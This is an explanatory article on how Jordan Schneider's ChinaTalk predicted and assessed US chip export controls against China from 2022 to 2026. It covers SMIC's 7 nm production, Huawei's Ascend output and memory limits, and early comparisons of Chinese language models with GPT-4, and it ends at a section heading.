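# Jordan Schneider's ChinaTalk on US chip export controls and China's AI gap, 2022–2025

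## The October 2022 chip controls and what Schneider predicted

Jordan Schneider is the founder and editor-in-chief of ChinaTalk, an American newsletter and podcast about China, technology and US policy. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration cut China off from the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making its own advanced chips. Over the following month Schneider interviewed a former export-control official and four analysts about the new rules and translated a Chinese-language reaction to them. He also made predictions about Chinese chipmaking, Beijing's response and future US policy, most of which can now be checked.

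ChinaTalk began as ChinaEconTalk, a podcast that Schneider hosted from Beijing alongside a weekly newsletter of translated WeChat articles, according to DigiChina's *Jordan Schneider*, his contributor page at a Stanford project. He had also worked for the Chinese video company Kuaishou, the hedge fund Bridgewater and the Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Jordan Schneider*. In October 2022 he also worked as a senior analyst at the Rhodium Group, a research firm. He covered China's technological rise and US-China technology relations there, according to UNAM's *Jordan Schneider*, a profile at Mexico's national university. His degrees are in history and economics, and he relied on guests for the engineering and the law. ChinaTalk now describes itself as a hybrid think tank and media outlet, counts White House staff among its readers,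 and lists the AI company Anthropic among its past funders.

### Nodes, lithography and AI chips

A chip is a piece of silicon packed with tiny switches called transistors. Manufacturers call each generation of their process a node and give it a number in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), such as 28 nm, 14 nm or 7 nm. A smaller number means a more advanced process, with faster chips that use less power, though the number is now only loosely a measurement. In 2022 the leading factories belonged to TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. China's best contract chipmaker was SMIC.

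Chipmakers print the circuit pattern onto the silicon with light, a step called lithography. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). Newer ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV), whose shorter wavelength draws finer lines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and it could not sell them to China even before October 2022. Some chipmaking machines take years to build and cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, according to The New York Times' *Biden Just Clobbered China's Chip Industry* (2022). Lithography is one of many stages in chipmaking. Other machines lay down thin films of metal, etch them away or inspect the result, and American firms dominate the markets for several of these machines.

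Logic chips perform calculations, DRAM holds data while a computer is working on it, and NAND flash stores data for the long term. The chips used for AI are logic chips, mostly graphics processors, that carry out many simple calculations at once. Training a large AI model takes thousands of them constantly exchanging results, so the speed of the links between chips matters as well as the speed of each chip. People in the field call the resulting processing power "compute".

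### The rules of 7 October

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had explained the thinking behind the rules three weeks earlier, in a speech on 16 September. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said that the United States had long followed a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, the new aim was to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He called computing, biotechnology and clean energy "force multipliers", meaning that progress in them speeds up progress in everything else. He also said that year's sanctions on Russia had shown that export controls could weaken an adversary over time as well as deny it technology.

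Schneider named this the "Sullivan Tech Doctrine". His first guest on the subject was Kevin Wolf, a lawyer and former export-control official whose clients included many of the affected companies. In Schneider's *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*, published on 11 October, Wolf called the speech "transformational". He said that export controls since the 1990s had mostly covered items with an identifiable link to weapons, and that Sullivan had returned to something closer to the Cold War practice of trying to hold a rival back across a whole field.

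Export controls are rules that require a government licence to sell listed goods, software or services to a given country or company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them, and it published the new ones as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). For AI chips it set two thresholds, and the control caught only a chip that reached both. One concerns calculation. Take the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second (TOPS) and multiply it by the length, in bits, of the numbers it is working on. The chip reaches the threshold if

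bits × TOPS ≥ 4,800.

A chip that performed 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers met the processing threshold exactly, as did one that performed 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. To be restricted, a chip also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, so a very fast processor with slower links stayed legal to sell. The Washington think tank CSIS explained in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* that this spared the processors in video game consoles and aimed the rule at chips built for networking in data centres. CSIS later wrote in *Where the Chips Fall* that the rule was based on the assumption that AI capability comes from raw processing power multiplied by the number of chips a user can link together.

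Selling such chips to China now required a licence, which BIS said it would refuse by default. The requirement also covered chips made abroad with US technology, under the foreign direct product rule, so a Chinese firm that designed its own AI chip above the thresholds could no longer have TSMC manufacture it. BIS applied a still wider version of the rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on its Entity List, including SenseTime, iFlytek and several national supercomputing centres. US exports to organisations on that list need a licence, which BIS usually refuses.

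The limits on chipmaking worked by factory. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), exporters needed a licence to supply a factory in China that made any of the following:

- logic chips at 16 or 14 nm or below, with the three-dimensional transistors that came in around that node
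- DRAM at 18 nm or below
- NAND flash with 128 layers or more

License applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while BIS would judge those for foreign-owned factories case by case. BIS also restricted exports of certain metal-deposition machines to any factory in China, and of parts to Chinese companies trying to build their own chipmaking machines.

The controls also restricted "US persons", which covered American citizens and residents as well as companies. From 12 October, they needed a licence to ship, help ship or service equipment for advanced chip factories in China, even if the equipment had no American content. Wolf called this "creative and novel", because until then the government had used such limits on people only for weapons-related work. The restriction mattered because, as CSIS pointed out, chip factories depend on their suppliers' engineers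 to repair and adjust the machines on site.

BIS justified the controls on military grounds, saying that advanced computing helps China model nuclear explosions, design hypersonic missiles and run surveillance systems. Schneider suggested to Wolf that America might instead want a long-term economic edge. Wolf answered that nothing in the rule indicated this, though he accepted that the overwhelming majority of uses for the restricted items were commercial. He expected the controls to work in the short term, but the United States had acted alone, and he thought that if its allies did not adopt similar rules, their companies would eventually supply what American companies could not.

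### The "annihilation" thread

Many people first learned of the rules from a Twitter thread that Schneider posted on 14 October 2022. He opened by writing that the controls were "wreaking havoc on China's chip industry" and that the clause on US persons was driving an "industry-wide decapitation". He then shared a translation of a Chinese-language thread by @lidangzzz, who said that every American executive and engineer in Chinese chipmaking had resigned the day before, after being forced to choose between their jobs and their citizenship, and that American suppliers had also left overnight. "This is what annihilation looks like," @lidangzzz wrote, describing the industry as "reduced to zero overnight" with "no chance of survival".

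The rule required a licence for certain kinds of support but did not threaten anyone's citizenship. Schneider expressed his own doubts at the end of the thread. He saw "a grain of truth" in it but thought the medium-term impact "may be a bit overstated". He guessed that toolmakers such as Lam Research had paused servicing while they worked out what the law allowed, and that BIS might adjust rules that had accidentally affected older factories. He did take seriously the hard decision facing Chinese chip executives with US passports.

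The caveats spread less widely than the opening. Within two days, the conservative blog Hot Air (2022) quoted the lines about havoc and decapitation under Schneider's name and gave Biden some grudging praise because of them.

The day after the thread, Schneider published a clarification in *Export Controls, Xi's S&T Dreams, and "Technological Vassaldom"*. He wrote that he should have made it more explicit that the first dozen tweets were the views of @lidangzzz, whom he described as a prominent tech influencer and US-based entrepreneur. He thought the tweets were interesting because they showed how Chinese industry, and probably Chinese officials, saw the rules. The "annihilation" claim should therefore not be counted among Schneider's predictions, although he introduced it in his own voice and brought it to its audience.

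What he did say in the clarification was that the controls touched a nerve. They forced China to depend on foreign factories and on the goodwill of BIS, which was exactly the "technological vassaldom" that Xi Jinping feared, and he thought them even more of a "Sputnik moment" than Trump's measures against Huawei. Whether the policy was right he declined to judge, because too much was uncertain. He listed what he did not know:

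- How would Beijing respond, and could a round of tit-for-tat push up inflation or hurt companies such as Apple and Tesla?
- Were the restricted technologies really critical to the military balance across the Taiwan Strait?
- Could the US government enforce the rules?
- Could China innovate its way around American technology, how soon and at what cost, and would Japanese, Korean, Taiwanese or European companies help?
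- Was the money in the CHIPS and Science Act, the new US subsidy law for chipmaking, enough to help America run faster, and had Washington identified the right technologies in the first place?
- Did the Sullivan doctrine make a war over Taiwan more or less likely?

### How long the controls would hold China back

By the end of October he had answered some of these questions in *A Bombshell For U.S.-China Tech Relations*, an essay for the magazine Noema. He granted that SMIC might have produced small runs of 7 nm chips in the past year, but wrote that without American technology, "doing so at scale will be impossible for perhaps a decade or more". This was his most precise forecast that autumn and the first to be tested, when Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm chip in 2023.

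The prediction has two conditions. "At scale" excludes a laboratory demonstration or a small batch. "Without American tech" is harder to define, because SMIC already owned a good deal of American equipment, and CSIS noted that Chinese firms had been buying far more machinery than they needed because they expected a ban. A factory running American machines bought before October 2022 was still using American technology, even if it could buy no more.

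Schneider's forecast rested on a broader one, that the chokepoints would prove "durable into the medium term", though he did not say how many years that meant. A chokepoint is a product or tool that few suppliers make and that a rival cannot soon replace. Schneider argued that companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on research over decades, and that design software and machine tools improve through use, so the leaders keep pulling ahead. He quoted Eric Breckenfeld of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, who thought that even a well-funded newcomer would need about a decade to build a working EUV machine and would quite possibly fail. This supports the general claim better than the claim about 7 nm, since SMIC had no EUV machines and had evidently managed its small runs without them.

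Schneider put the point more strongly in a Vox interview on 5 November, Michael Bluhm's *Biden's hugely consequential high-tech export ban on China, explained by an expert* (2022). He said the controls were "essentially freezing in place" the level that Chinese factories had reached, and that further advance was "largely closed off to them". To catch up, he said, China would have to reproduce thousands of steps of a global supply chain at home. He expected less disruption to older chips, where Chinese firms could carry on with "business as usual", although in the Noema essay he had expected them to struggle to service and replace the machines that made those chips too.

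Schneider had tried out much of this on a panel of analysts a week or so after the Wolf interview, published as *US-China Chip War with the Chip Avengers*. Jay Goldberg, who writes the newsletter Digits to Dollars, held the view closest to his. Goldberg thought the United States had gained "a ten-year window". By his account, China had spent over a hundred billion dollars in a decade, and SMIC was still as far behind TSMC as when it started, despite hiring away TSMC's staff. He too distinguished what a laboratory can do from what a business can do. A Chinese institute might well make one advanced wafer (the silicon disc from which chips are cut) a day, but a commercial factory makes 30,000 a month.

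Doug O'Laughlin, of the newsletter Fabricated Knowledge, agreed that scale was difficult to achieve but doubted the rest. He said the memory maker YMTC already had plans as good as those of its Western rivals, and that SMIC might have narrowed its gap without earlier US controls. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had each caught up by having the state pay for years of losses until the industry became competitive. China had learned this method, and O'Laughlin suspected its government would accept no return on a hundred billion dollars if it got a chip industry. Goldberg replied that catching up is different from becoming a leader, which few economies have managed. They were disagreeing about how to interpret the past decade. Ten years looks about right if SMIC's slow progress reflected its own limits, but if American interference slowed it, its record is weaker evidence of what a determined state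 can do.

Martin Chorzempa, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, questioned the idea of a freeze because BIS had set its thresholds at levels China had already reached. China could already make logic chips at 14 to 16 nm and NAND flash at the restricted level, and the Chinese firm Biren had designed processors that reached the AI threshold. Chorzempa read the controls as an attempt to "roll back and degrade" China's capabilities. CSIS likewise concluded that the United States was trying to put SMIC's 14 nm production line out of business. On this reading, the first test of the controls was whether China's existing production lines would survive, a lower bar than making 7 nm chips in quantity.

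### How Beijing and Washington would react

Schneider expected the controls to lead to more state control of China's chip industry, a "redoubling of state support" and more industrial espionage, until perhaps a financial crisis limited what China could spend. Some American officials might have hoped that the pressure would instead make Beijing rethink its industrial policy. Schneider based his prediction partly on history. Mao built the bomb after losing Soviet help with his nuclear programme, and later Chinese leaders took that success as a model for developing technology under pressure. Xi had also just promised the Communist Party's congress "breakthroughs in core technologies". Schneider told Bluhm that he found it hard to imagine China's leaders "not taking this as a challenge".

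Schneider was less consistent about retaliation. At the end of the Wolf interview, he offered the "hot take" that China would retaliate against the controls, though he noted that it had done little to American business after earlier measures. By the time of the Noema essay, he thought Beijing might be tempted to retaliate but that "its leverage is weak" because it had no true chokepoint of its own. He considered whether China could withhold rare earths, metals that electronics makers need and whose supply China dominates, or packaging, which encloses a finished chip so that it can go onto a circuit board. He wrote that withholding either would cause "a few months to a year of disruption", after which new capacity would probably open in countries such as Vietnam, Malaysia, Australia and India. This would hurt Chinese industry's long-term prospects and reduce its share of the world market.

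Schneider made an exception for Apple and Tesla, which sold to Chinese consumers and had Chinese competitors. Even with those two companies, he thought Beijing would hesitate, because Apple's production lines employed millions of people and the zero-COVID policy was already slowing growth. He was predicting how much damage China could do, and left open whether it would try.

His guests mostly agreed. O'Laughlin thought that cutting off packaging would be a "Pyrrhic victory" within three to five years, as the work moved to Southeast Asia. Reva Goujon, a colleague of Schneider's at Rhodium, said China could retaliate less conspicuously by holding up mergers between foreign companies. Goldberg saw no great levers for Beijing "anytime soon", but he had written that its growing strength in batteries, machine tools and electrical equipment might provide some later. Schneider read that passage aloud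 to the panel, but nothing like it appears in the Noema essay.

In his last forecast, Schneider wrote in Noema that a centrist Democrat had now committed himself to intense competition, which closed off a more conciliatory approach "for a long time to come". A Republican House in 2023 and a possible Republican president two years later "would almost certainly ramp up restrictions". He told Bluhm that the controls marked "a point of no return for the relationship". He reasoned that if even the more cautious party now supported containment, nobody was left to argue for reversing it. Yet the same essay said that the "heart" of Trump, the Republican most likely to run, "didn't really seem in it". As president, Trump had punished the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE and then ordered his own Commerce Department to rescue it, complaining of "too many jobs in China lost". Schneider based his forecast on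 the drift of both parties and did not connect it with this history, but it was Trump himself who loosened some of the controls in 2025.

### His hedges

Schneider was more confident about chip factories than about what they would mean for AI or military power. He called it "an open question" whether the chokepoints would matter to the overall balance of power. One reason he gave in the Noema essay was that China might obtain enough chips illegally to run the models it needed for better missiles. He had already asked Wolf whether anyone could stop smugglers from bringing in tens of thousands of Nvidia processors, and Wolf conceded that enforcement would be "really, really difficult". CSIS cited a precedent from 2015, when the Obama administration barred Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, which kept getting them through shell companies.

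Chinese commercial firms could also legally use high-end chips in data centres abroad, at least while the Biden administration lasted. Finally, researchers were learning so quickly how to train AI models with less computing that compute might cease to be "a limiting factor in development altogether". Few people outside the field took much notice of this possibility until DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, drew attention to it in January 2025. These hedges are consistent with Schneider's forecast about 7 nm chips, since he could be right about SMIC even if China came close to the American lead in AI with chips that it had smuggled, rented or learned to use more sparingly.

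## Chinese chipmaking under the controls, from Huawei's 2023 phone onward

On 29 August 2023, while US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting Beijing, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro phone. SMIC had made its processor, the Kirin 9000S, on a 7 nm line, less than eleven months after Washington set out to hold Chinese logic chips at 14 nm. Both companies were already on the Entity List. Two weeks later, Schneider gave Huawei's engineers "serious credit" in ChinaTalk's *Huawei's Breakthrough* (2023). He noted that the research firm TechInsights had taken the phone apart and traced nearly all its components to Chinese firms. The main exception was some South Korean memory.

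### Making a 7 nm chip without EUV

The finest detail that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k₁ covers everything else in the process that affects the image's sharpness. SMIC's best machines use 193 nm DUV light and put a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. *Tech War or Phony War?* (Fuller 2023), a Copenhagen Business School professor's study of the equipment controls, gives the machines' limit as about 38 nm.

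The densest layers of a 7 nm chip need lines closer together than one such exposure can print. So the factory splits a layer's pattern into two or more sets of lines, prints one set, and prints the next in the gaps. Each extra pass takes machine time and adds chances for error. The passes must also line up to within a few nanometres, an alignment engineers call overlay.

Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) pointed out in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that TSMC had made 7 nm chips in volume on ASML's 1980i, a DUV machine. SMIC could still buy that machine legally, partly because of a mistake in the 2022 rule. Fuller explains that BIS restricted machines that could print at 45 nm or finer, but set k₁ at 0.35 when calculating resolution. That gives 50 nm for machines that can print at 38 nm, so the rule didn't cover them.

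How much the phone mattered depended on yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work well enough to sell. Some commentators put SMIC's yield at 10%. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis disputed this on *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*, a ChinaTalk podcast episode from September 2023, citing evidence he called "soft". A source had told him that SMIC had about twice as many defects per square centimetre as TSMC, which would be respectable for a newcomer, though he admitted this was hearsay. TechInsights' images showed straight metal lines and transistors, whereas a process with problems often produces wavy ones. Benchmark scores posted online also varied little between phones. When Samsung had trouble with a new process for a Qualcomm chip, performance differed by as much as 10% between phones with that chip.

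Patel's written analysis put SMIC's defect density at about 0.14 per square centimetre. If defects land at random, the share of chips without any is e^(−area × density). For a phone chip of one square centimetre, that share would be 87%. The pieces of silicon, or dies, in Huawei's main AI chip of 2025 measure about 6.65 square centimetres each, according to the research group Epoch AI, and only 39% of them would be free of defects. Neither percentage subtracts chips that work but run too slowly. Patel's evidence therefore implied much better yields for Huawei's phone chips than for its AI chips. By 2025 he and his colleagues were calling SMIC's 7 nm yields "poor", partly because the AI dies are so large.

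### What Schneider changed his mind about

In his September essay, Schneider wrote that American officials had kept the limit at 14 nm because they doubted their allies would accept stricter controls. They had probably also assumed that DUV machines could not make competitive AI chips at scale. "Many of these assumptions are now under question," he wrote. The phone showed that Chinese firms could "close the gap" under rules that withheld only the most advanced technology, and the freeze he had described in 2022 had not happened.

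He still thought China depended on foreign tools. On the podcast he said China could not make 7 nm, 14 nm or even 28 nm chips "without Western tooling, equipment, and support". In the essay he wrote that the machines already in China would eventually stop working if the United States also stopped companies from servicing them. A full blockade, which nobody had adopted, might put "a decade or more" between China and the leading edge. In 2022 he had used almost the same words about the rules BIS had just published, which were much less strict than a blockade.

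Taken literally, his 2022 forecast about 7 nm chips remains untested, because SMIC has never had to work "without American tech". Patel said on the podcast that SMIC obtained machines through shell companies or with licences. Most tools that a factory buys for 28 nm production can also make 7 nm chips. Fuller, who interviewed people in the industry, found that BIS had licensed equipment very loosely and called the Huawei chip "a direct result" of this.

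But Schneider was predicting what the new rules would do, and that prediction failed within a year. He had treated the controls as if they took full effect when they were announced. SMIC has since reached production "at scale" too. By 2025 Huawei was making more than 50 million smartphone chips a year, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Schneider in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*.

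In the September essay, Schneider also endorsed a forecast from SemiAnalysis. He thought it likely that, without tighter controls, Huawei and several other Chinese firms would have chips on a par with the A100, Nvidia's 2020 flagship, within two years. SMIC would make them on its 7 nm process "at significant volumes". In the original forecast, Patel and colleagues went further, expecting a true 5 nm chip from SMIC in 2025 or 2026 if the rules didn't change. They estimated that making one with DUV would raise lithography costs by 55% to 60%. Since lithography is only about 30% of the cost of processing a wafer, the total would rise by around 20% before any loss of yield, an increase that China's subsidies could cover.

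### The rules of October 2023 and December 2024

BIS tightened the controls on 17 October 2023. The 2022 rule had spared fast chips if their links ran below 600 gigabytes a second, so Nvidia had cut the links on its newer flagship, the H100, to 400 and sold the chip to China as the H800. Its processing power and memory speed stayed the same. Patel and colleagues thought the slower links barely mattered, since in the largest clusters each processor sends only about 50 gigabytes a second beyond its own server. DeepSeek later trained its models on H800s.

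The revision no longer exempted chips for having slower links, and it added a test of processing power relative to chip area so that companies could not export the same power as several smaller chips. Sellers of chips just under the limit now had to notify BIS, which had 25 days to respond. Foreign subsidiaries of companies with headquarters in China also needed licences. Patel called the chip rule "near perfect" on Pagoda Capital News's *New Export Controls!* (2023), a ChinaTalk episode recorded just after the release, though he expected some smuggling. Schneider complained that officials should have seen the problem ten months earlier. He also noted that Chinese firms could still rent the banned chips through American cloud services.

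The Dutch had already restricted DUV machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nm or less. The new US equipment rules raised the American threshold to 2.4 nm, which brought in ASML's 1980i. Fuller thought this could push China back to 14 nm if officials enforced it. But BIS also narrowed its wording from equipment "capable of" advanced production to equipment "designed for" it, and left an opening for research factories. Two years later SemiAnalysis reported that ASML could still sell 1980-series machines to China, even to some SMIC sites.

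On 2 December 2024 the Biden administration banned sales to China of all but the older types of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that feeds data quickly to an AI chip. HBM accounts for about half the cost of making a leading AI chip, and South Korean companies had been free to sell it to China. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking machines that contain any chip made with American equipment, which covers nearly every such machine in the world, but exempted shipments from Japan and the Netherlands. It added many more Chinese toolmakers and suspected front companies to the Entity List.

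ChinaTalk responded with *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024), in which Schneider gave the package a "C+", blaming its delay and its concessions to industry. He thought it had been clear for 18 months that the equipment controls were not slowing China as intended. BIS had left CXMT, China's leading memory maker, off the Entity List. Greg Allen of CSIS found it "baffling" that officials would ban foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but spare the company most likely to make a substitute. BIS had also given suppliers until the end of the month to comply, and Schneider predicted "planes loaded with high-bandwidth memory flying to China over the holidays".

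He was right about that. Samsung alone sent China seven million stacks of HBM between the ban's announcement and its enforcement, according to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. But "misfires" now looks too harsh for the memory ban itself, because HBM became the main limit on Huawei's production of AI chips once the company had used up much of its stockpile.

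### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

By SemiAnalysis's count, Huawei shipped about 507,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2024 and was on course for 805,000 in 2025. The best of them, the 910C, joins two dies in one package, and on paper it came close to the H100. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, in violation of the controls. Leaving aside losses in packaging, that was enough for every Ascend it shipped in both years. SMIC also made some of the dies, and Patel and colleagues believed that by 2025 it could supply more than Huawei had memory for. Chinese designers had A100-class chips in volume by the time SemiAnalysis had forecast, but they relied heavily on Taiwanese manufacturing as well as SMIC. The forecast also depended on the rules staying loose, and BIS had tightened them twice.

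The United States moved against this route again in November 2026. Chip factories can no longer take a customer's word for how well a chip will perform, according to Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. TSMC responded by halting some Chinese orders at 16 nm and below from customers without a US licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). That leaves most Chinese AI chip designers with TSMC's 28 nm and 40 nm production lines.

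In autumn 2025, McGuire gave Schneider his own estimates of the gap, and Schneider called the case "very compelling". The newer figures below are Epoch AI's estimates from 2026.

| | McGuire, 2025 | Newer estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei AI chips made in 2025 | 200,000–300,000 | 800,000 |
| Huawei AI chips made in 2026 | 600,000 | 1.5 million |
| Nvidia AI chips in 2025 | 5 million | 4.5 million |
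| Nvidia's lead in total compute produced | at least 10 times, perhaps 50–100 | about 25 times (2026) |
| Nvidia's lead per chip in 2027 | 26 times | 17.5 times |

His figures for Huawei's output were far too low. The 200,000 came from the US Commerce Department, and the 600,000 came from an unconfirmed Bloomberg report that covered only the 910C, as Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* shows. His conclusion is better supported than those figures. Epoch AI converts each company's output into H100 equivalents and gets 880,000 for Huawei in 2026 against 23 million for Nvidia. On paper, that puts Huawei below 4% of Nvidia's compute, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. Huawei's less mature software probably makes the real gap wider.

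McGuire had also noticed that Huawei's chips for 2026 would be weaker than the 910C in some respects. He wondered whether TSMC had made more of the earlier dies than people realised, which would mean SMIC was struggling. Later evidence favours this explanation. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies inside. For the 910C's successor, the Ascend 950, Huawei cut each die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably because SMIC could not make enough good large ones. The 950 has about half the processing power of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping four years earlier.

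McGuire may prove too pessimistic about timing. He expected no Chinese chip as good as the H100 until the last quarter of 2027. Huawei has since moved the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, up to the first quarter of 2027, according to the Russian trade report *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (Открытые системы, 2026). Huawei says the 960 will be about twice as powerful as the 950, which would bring it level with the H100. But Huawei has not yet shipped a 960, and when it announced the new date it admitted that supply could not keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

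### Memory, SMIC's process and lithography

McGuire called HBM Huawei's "number one constraint", and projections for 2026 support this. Of the 1.5 million Ascends Epoch AI expects for the year, about 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM, and only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. The other 750,000 use no HBM.

In 2025 SemiAnalysis wrote that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and that slower kinds of memory would not suit leading models. Huawei designed a version of the 950 around slower memory anyway, with half the 910C's memory bandwidth. This version is meant for the stage at which a model reads a prompt, which depends more on calculation than on memory speed. The design lets Huawei ship more chips, but they are less versatile. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer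 to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that the price of the better version, which uses HBM, recently rose by 60% because components were scarce. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its compute output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

SMIC's factories are also busy, with fifteen Chinese chip designers competing for their 7 nm-class capacity, according to Liang and Li (2026), *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*. Liang and Li see this as a more immediate limit than chip design. SMIC's process has improved since the Mate 60 Pro, but less than SemiAnalysis expected. In 2023, SemiAnalysis predicted that SMIC's next process, N+3, would fit over 130 million transistors into a square millimetre. N+3 actually fits 113 million, about half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. Huawei's best phone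 chip of late 2025 performed like the chip in a three-year-old flagship Android phone, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Lee (2026), *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*.

Denser chips would need EUV, or many more passes with DUV. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, and thinks SMIC will get no further than the equivalent of 5 nm this decade. Huawei is instead turning to stacking layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but does not plan to use it in an Ascend chip until 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips in 2028, made on a far denser process.

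### Did the controls slow China or spur it on?

In September 2025, Schneider said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that without controls SMIC would be "further along than even Intel is today". Chhabra, a former Biden technology official who had moved to Anthropic, agreed, and neither offered much evidence for the comparison.

There is good evidence that the controls at least deprived China of a large amount of AI hardware. McGuire pointed out that in 2019 Huawei designed, and TSMC made, what was on paper the most powerful AI chip in the world. By his account, after Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC, Huawei made no more AI chips until 2024, when it produced a substantially worse one. SemiAnalysis also changed its mind. Its 2023 report was subtitled "US Sanctions Have Failed", but in 2025 it concluded that the controls had been "effective in constraining" Chinese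 production. It estimated that a shortage of HBM would limit Huawei to about 300,000 910Cs in 2026, when it could otherwise have made over five million.

Schneider's counterfactual, in which SMIC gets ahead of Intel, also requires undoing older restrictions, because SMIC would have needed EUV machines. Without the restrictions on Huawei, SMIC's most valuable customer would have gone back to TSMC. A demanding customer helps a factory fix the faults in a new process, as Apple does for TSMC, and Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to do the same for SMIC. China as a whole would surely have more AI chips without the controls, but it is much less clear whether SMIC would be making better ones.

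A month before the October 2022 rules, ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022) made the opposing argument that broad equipment controls would hurt American suppliers and might do little to stop Chinese innovation. According to Fuller, Chinese toolmakers' share of Chinese factories' purchases of thin-film deposition machines rose from 8.5% in 2020 to 25% in the first ten months of 2022. Nearly all of that growth came before the October rules, so earlier sanctions and Chinese subsidies explain it better than those rules do. The growth was also concentrated in older nodes, and Chinese firms had made almost no progress in lithography or in the machines that inspect wafers for defects.

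More recent evidence comes mostly from sales. SMIC had its first $3 billion quarter in 2026, with revenue up 36% on the year before, and James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, credits the sanctions with giving it a captive AI market. Huawei's Eric Xu says that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). This revenue helps Chinese chipmakers by paying for research and new factories. It is weaker evidence of how good their chips are, because their customers have so few alternatives. The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese labs still train largely on Nvidia hardware.

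Both sides expect China to keep replacing foreign chip technology with its own. Industry observers in the state-run Global Times call this substitution irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*). Chhabra, who defends the controls, also saw almost no chance of stopping it, and dated China's decision to the first Trump administration's actions against ZTE and Huawei. If they are right, the 2022 controls sped up a shift that was already under way, and loosening them now would not restore China's old dependence. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. How long the delay lasts depends above all on when a Chinese company can sell SMIC a DUV machine as good as the 1980i, and then on how much longer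 EUV takes.

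## How far behind Chinese AI models were, before and after DeepSeek

In June 2023 the AI policy researcher Helen Toner co-wrote a Foreign Affairs article that put China "years, not months" behind its competitors in large language models. Schneider also assumed a long lag that September, when he asked the investor James Wang in ChinaTalk's *Deep Tech VC on AI, Chips, & US-China Competition* why Chinese models were "lagging so far behind" even though the research papers were public. Wang, whose firm sponsored the episode, said he was speculating, but suggested that companies spent a lot of energy complying with China's rules on what a model may do, and that many entrepreneurs were trying to leave after earlier crackdowns on the tech industry. He did not mention a shortage of chips.

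### ChinaTalk's tests of late 2023

Two months later, in *Putting China's Top LLMs to the Test*, the anonymous contributor L-Squared and ChinaTalk editor Irene Zhang checked Toner's claim. The verdicts are theirs, not Schneider's. They tested three Chinese models against OpenAI's GPT-4: Kimi, from the start-up Moonshot AI; ERNIE 4.0, from the search company Baidu; and ChatGLM2, from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University.

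The two testers gave each model ten prompts, two for each of five kinds of office work: editing English, brainstorming and planning, summarising, writing Chinese, and looking things up online. They compared the answers by reading them and did not give scores.

ERNIE did badly. It accepted only 2,000 characters at a time, and it summarised a podcast about Kenya as a comparison of North and South Tasmania. ChatGLM gave links that didn't work and refused to summarise an article from the Communist Party's theory journal. Kimi could take in about 200,000 Chinese characters, eight times as many as the version of GPT-4 the testers used, and its links worked. GPT-4 edited English better and answered questions about Taiwan that Kimi refused to answer. The testers saw little difference on the other four kinds of work and concluded that the gap between Kimi and GPT-4 was "not that big".

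The testers also called their method "far from rigorous". Ten prompts can show that a Chinese chatbot was good enough for an office worker, which was news in 2023, but not that it was as capable as GPT-4, because both models can write a polite email or a social media advert. None of the tasks involved programming or mathematics. SuperCLUE, a Chinese leaderboard, put GPT-4 seventeen points ahead of Kimi, though the testers distrusted it because it had also ranked ERNIE above GPT-4 in one category.

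Later measurements suggest that Toner was too pessimistic about China and the office tests were too generous. Epoch AI estimates that no Chinese model surpassed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release.

### "The Chinese AI lab to watch"

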